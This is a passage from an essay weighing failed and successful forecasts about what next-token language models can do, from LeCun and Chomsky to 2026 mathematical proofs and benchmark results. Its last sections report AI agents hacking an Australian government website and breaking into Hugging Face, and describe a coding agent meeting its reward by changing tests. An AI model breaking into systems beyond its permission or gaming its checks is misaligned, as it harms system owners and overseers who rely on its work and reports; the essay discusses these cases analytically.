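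LeCun's example has since become famous, so a newer model may have been trained on the answer. A better test would change the situation, for example by hanging a lamp from the ceiling with its shade an inch above the table. Pushing the table would not move the lamp, but a model that had only memorized LeCun's example might predict that it moves.

The forecast assumed that a model can learn a fact only from text that states it. But learning the rule about objects on tables also helps a model predict passages that don't state the rule, such as descriptions of suitcases on moving trains or waiters carrying trays of glasses.

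Brown University (2026) reported in April that LeCun still thinks machines need a new approach to build a world model, which he defines as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes him as saying that language models are "just never going to get there" on everyday things that require some common sense and planning. This claim is harder to check than the forecast about the table, because LeCun gives no specific task or success rate.

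### Explanation and impossible languages

In the *New York Times* essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argued that programs like ChatGPT, because they work by prediction, lack the most critical capacity of any intelligence, the ability to say what could and could not be the case. In their example, "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity. They wrote that machine learning describes and predicts but "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws".

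Their argument conflates predicting events with predicting text. A program may not need an explanation to forecast where the apple will be in half a second, but it often has to produce one to predict the next sentence of a physics textbook, because the textbook contains explanations.

*Chomsky on ChatGPT*, a post on LessWrong, replied that anyone who had spent time with ChatGPT knew it could explain causes. A forum user's impression is weak evidence, and repeating the standard account of gravity is an easy test. But the essay had said that these programs could not explain anything, so passing even an easy test would count against that claim.

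Chomsky and his co-authors also argued that people can learn only languages with a certain kind of structure, while programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained small versions of GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it with rules that no human language has, such as putting a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. The networks learned ordinary English more efficiently. This counts against "equal facility", at least for these networks and languages, though it does not show that the networks learn language as children do.

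Another of the essay's examples was "John is too stubborn to talk to". Chomsky and his co-authors did not report any program's answer. They wrote only that a program "may well" take the sentence to mean that John won't talk to anyone, so a correct answer would not refute them. Since the sentence is now well known, a new pair would make a better test. For example, Priya would do the arguing in "Priya is too busy to argue", but somebody else would in "Priya is too busy to argue with".

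One of their criticisms has held up well. They complained that enthusiasts were proud of programs that correctly predict the motion of bodies without using Newton's laws. Two years later, Vafa and colleagues' transformer turned out to predict orbits this way. Unlike a physics textbook, its training data contained no explanations.

### Forecasts that held, and forecasts by optimists

The most successful forecasts from the objective were about tendencies. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do worse when the right answer was improbable text, and later found traces of the effect in o1, which did not exist when they made the prediction. Kalai and Vempala's theorem correctly implies that base models will invent obscure facts. Both forecasts are compatible with a model sometimes decoding an unusual cipher or admitting that it doesn't know a birthday.

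Sceptics who reasoned from other evidence also underestimated the models. Aschenbrenner recounts that when the MATH benchmark appeared in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of its problems. The benchmark's creators extrapolated from existing trends and concluded that making models larger would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning. Professional forecasters expected a score of about 13% by June 2022, but the best model, Google's Minerva, reached 50%. Minerva answered each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, so its score did not come from size alone. By 2024 scores were above 90%.

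The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar mistake in January 2023. After GPT-3.5 got a D on his midterm exam, he bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later. Caplan and the forecasters had looked at results rather than training objectives, so some of the failed predictions by Bender and Koller or LeCun may reflect how fast the field was moving rather than a problem with reasoning from the objective.

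People who took good text prediction as evidence of understanding also have a mixed record. In 2023 Sutskever and Yudkowsky both argued that training on human text does not limit a model to human ability. Models have since solved mathematical problems that no human had solved. But companies also trained these models with rewards for correct answers, so their success doesn't show that better text prediction was enough. Hinton's stronger claim, that understanding is the only way to predict well, fares worse. In 2022 small models predicted web text better than people did, although they wrote less coherently than people.

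Aschenbrenner's own forecasts did better, but he derived them mainly from trends in computing power and test scores. In June 2024 he expected models to outscore experts on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, within a generation or two. Claude 3 Opus then scored about 60%, and experts in the relevant field about 80%. Three months later, OpenAI reported that o1 had outscored the experts. He also forecast another jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which is harder to check because there is no agreed way to measure such a jump.

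### "Cannot reason" and "cannot produce anything new"

The broadest forecasts are that a next-token predictor cannot reason or can only rearrange what people have already written. Mathematics is a good test of these forecasts because a proof of an open problem cannot have been in the training text. A computer can also check the proof, so the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to read meaning into a program's output, can't explain the result.

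In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room one needs to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

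On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude on the invariant subspace problem, and *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes the result. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved kind of transformation, on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed part of the space into itself, other than the part that contains only zero. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such part into itself. For decades nobody had known whether such an operator could exist, so the question was about what is possible, though not about causes.

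These proofs may recombine known techniques, as most human proofs do. But if recombination can settle problems that defeated specialists for decades, we can't infer what a model is unable to do from the fact that it recombines. The proofs don't show how often a model succeeds on problems of this kind, and measuring that would require a test with many tasks.

ARC-AGI-3 is such a test, made up of small, unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%. A prediction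 that the March scores were a permanent limit would have been proved wrong within eight months. The gap between Astra's two scores also shows that a model's abilities depend partly on the software around it.

Long software projects test a different claim, that small errors must ruin long outputs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. At ten tokens a line, that is over 5 million tokens. If one token in 10,000 were a fatal error and nobody could fix it, LeCun's formula would give a chance of success of

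$$(1-0.0001)^{5{,}350{,}000} \approx 10^{-232}.$$

In programming, compilers and tests expose many errors, which a model can then repair, so those conditions don't hold. The existing program also specified what the new one had to do, so the port is better evidence of sustained, accurate work than of originality.

The Bun port does bear on a complaint from one of Piper's readers in The Argument. The reader had asked Claude to add a major feature to a project, then spent so long finding subtle bugs that using Claude saved no time and may have lost some. The reader suspected that Claude was impressive only for trivial programs that nobody would need to maintain. Bun is not trivial, but one successful port doesn't show how often other programmers would have the reader's experience.

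### From predicting tokens to being harmless

Some people accept that models are capable but still conclude that a token predictor cannot be dangerous. Piper writes that the slogan, if true, would be grounds to dismiss warnings about AIs acting against human interests. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly concede that it would be hard to see mere token predictors as an existential threat. Both sources reject the description, arguing that today's models are more than token predictors, but they could also have rejected the inference that a token predictor is harmless.

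A careful version of that step is that only something with aims of its own can be a danger in its own right, and that training gives a model no aims, only a target that engineers chose. On this view, any harm that follows is the work of the people who built the model, gave it instructions or failed to secure their computers.

Norman Lewis argues along these lines in *spiked*, discussing the *Financial Times* report on the OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website. The newspaper described agents as bots that perform complex tasks "independently based on human instructions", and said the hack was likely to heighten anxiety about AI breaking free from human control. Lewis finds this contradictory. If the agent was following human instructions, he says, the hack resulted from human agency, or rather stupidity, and possibly from poor engineering and weak security. He cites Bender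 and Nanna Inie, who want writers to assign agency to the people who build and use AI systems.

Lewis has a good point about responsibility. "The AI did it" is a poor excuse for a company that released an unsafe product, and talk of machines breaking free can distract from a website that needed better security. Describing a model in human terms can also suggest the wrong dangers. Someone who thinks of it as a resentful employee may look for signs of a grudge and overlook a badly written instruction.

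An agent can act on instructions and still act independently, because a broad task leaves it to choose many steps that nobody specified. For example, when a homeowner asks a contractor to clear the garden, the contractor decides what to cut and may fell a neighbour's tree.

Lewis's preferred term for a goal, "success condition", makes the problem easier to see. Suppose engineers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes every test. The agent can meet this condition by writing a correct program or by changing the tests. We can expect that training may strengthen whichever method succeeds without assuming that the agent wants anything. Many safety researchers worry about this gap between the condition engineers specified and the result they intended.

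Software can also do serious harm without a motive. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about 440 million dollars in 45 minutes. Lewis himself says that it is generally harmless to describe a chess program as wanting to protect its queen. A chess program with no real desires will still beat a player who ignores its threats.

A model's effect on the world depends on where its output goes. If a model writes a command to delete a folder, the folder is unaffected when a person just reads the command on a screen, but it is deleted when another program runs the command. The tokens and the training objective are the same in both cases. To assess the danger, we need to know what the model tends to do in similar situations, which tools and passwords it has, and whether anybody can stop it in time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for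 sharing AI models.

Assigning responsibility to people helps a court decide who should pay for the damage, but it doesn't help an engineer estimate how likely the damage is or how large it might be. Both matter even if people made every decision to build and connect the system.

### Meaning and future risk

None of these results settles whether models understand language in Bender and Koller's sense. Verifying a proof about operators by computer doesn't show whether the model that wrote it connects its words to anything outside language. Searle could accept every proof and every working program and still deny that the model understands, since he assumed that the man in the room gives perfect answers. The results are even weaker evidence about consciousness, because the forecasts that failed were only about what models would do.

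The failed forecasts remove one reason for confidence that AI will stay harmless, but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is. Piper writes that there are reasons to think AI will never develop the kind of will that could turn against humanity, and reasons to demand action now. Another reader of her article complained that some people treat the failure of the "stochastic parrot" view as proof that superintelligence will arrive within five to ten years, a conclusion that also doesn't follow.
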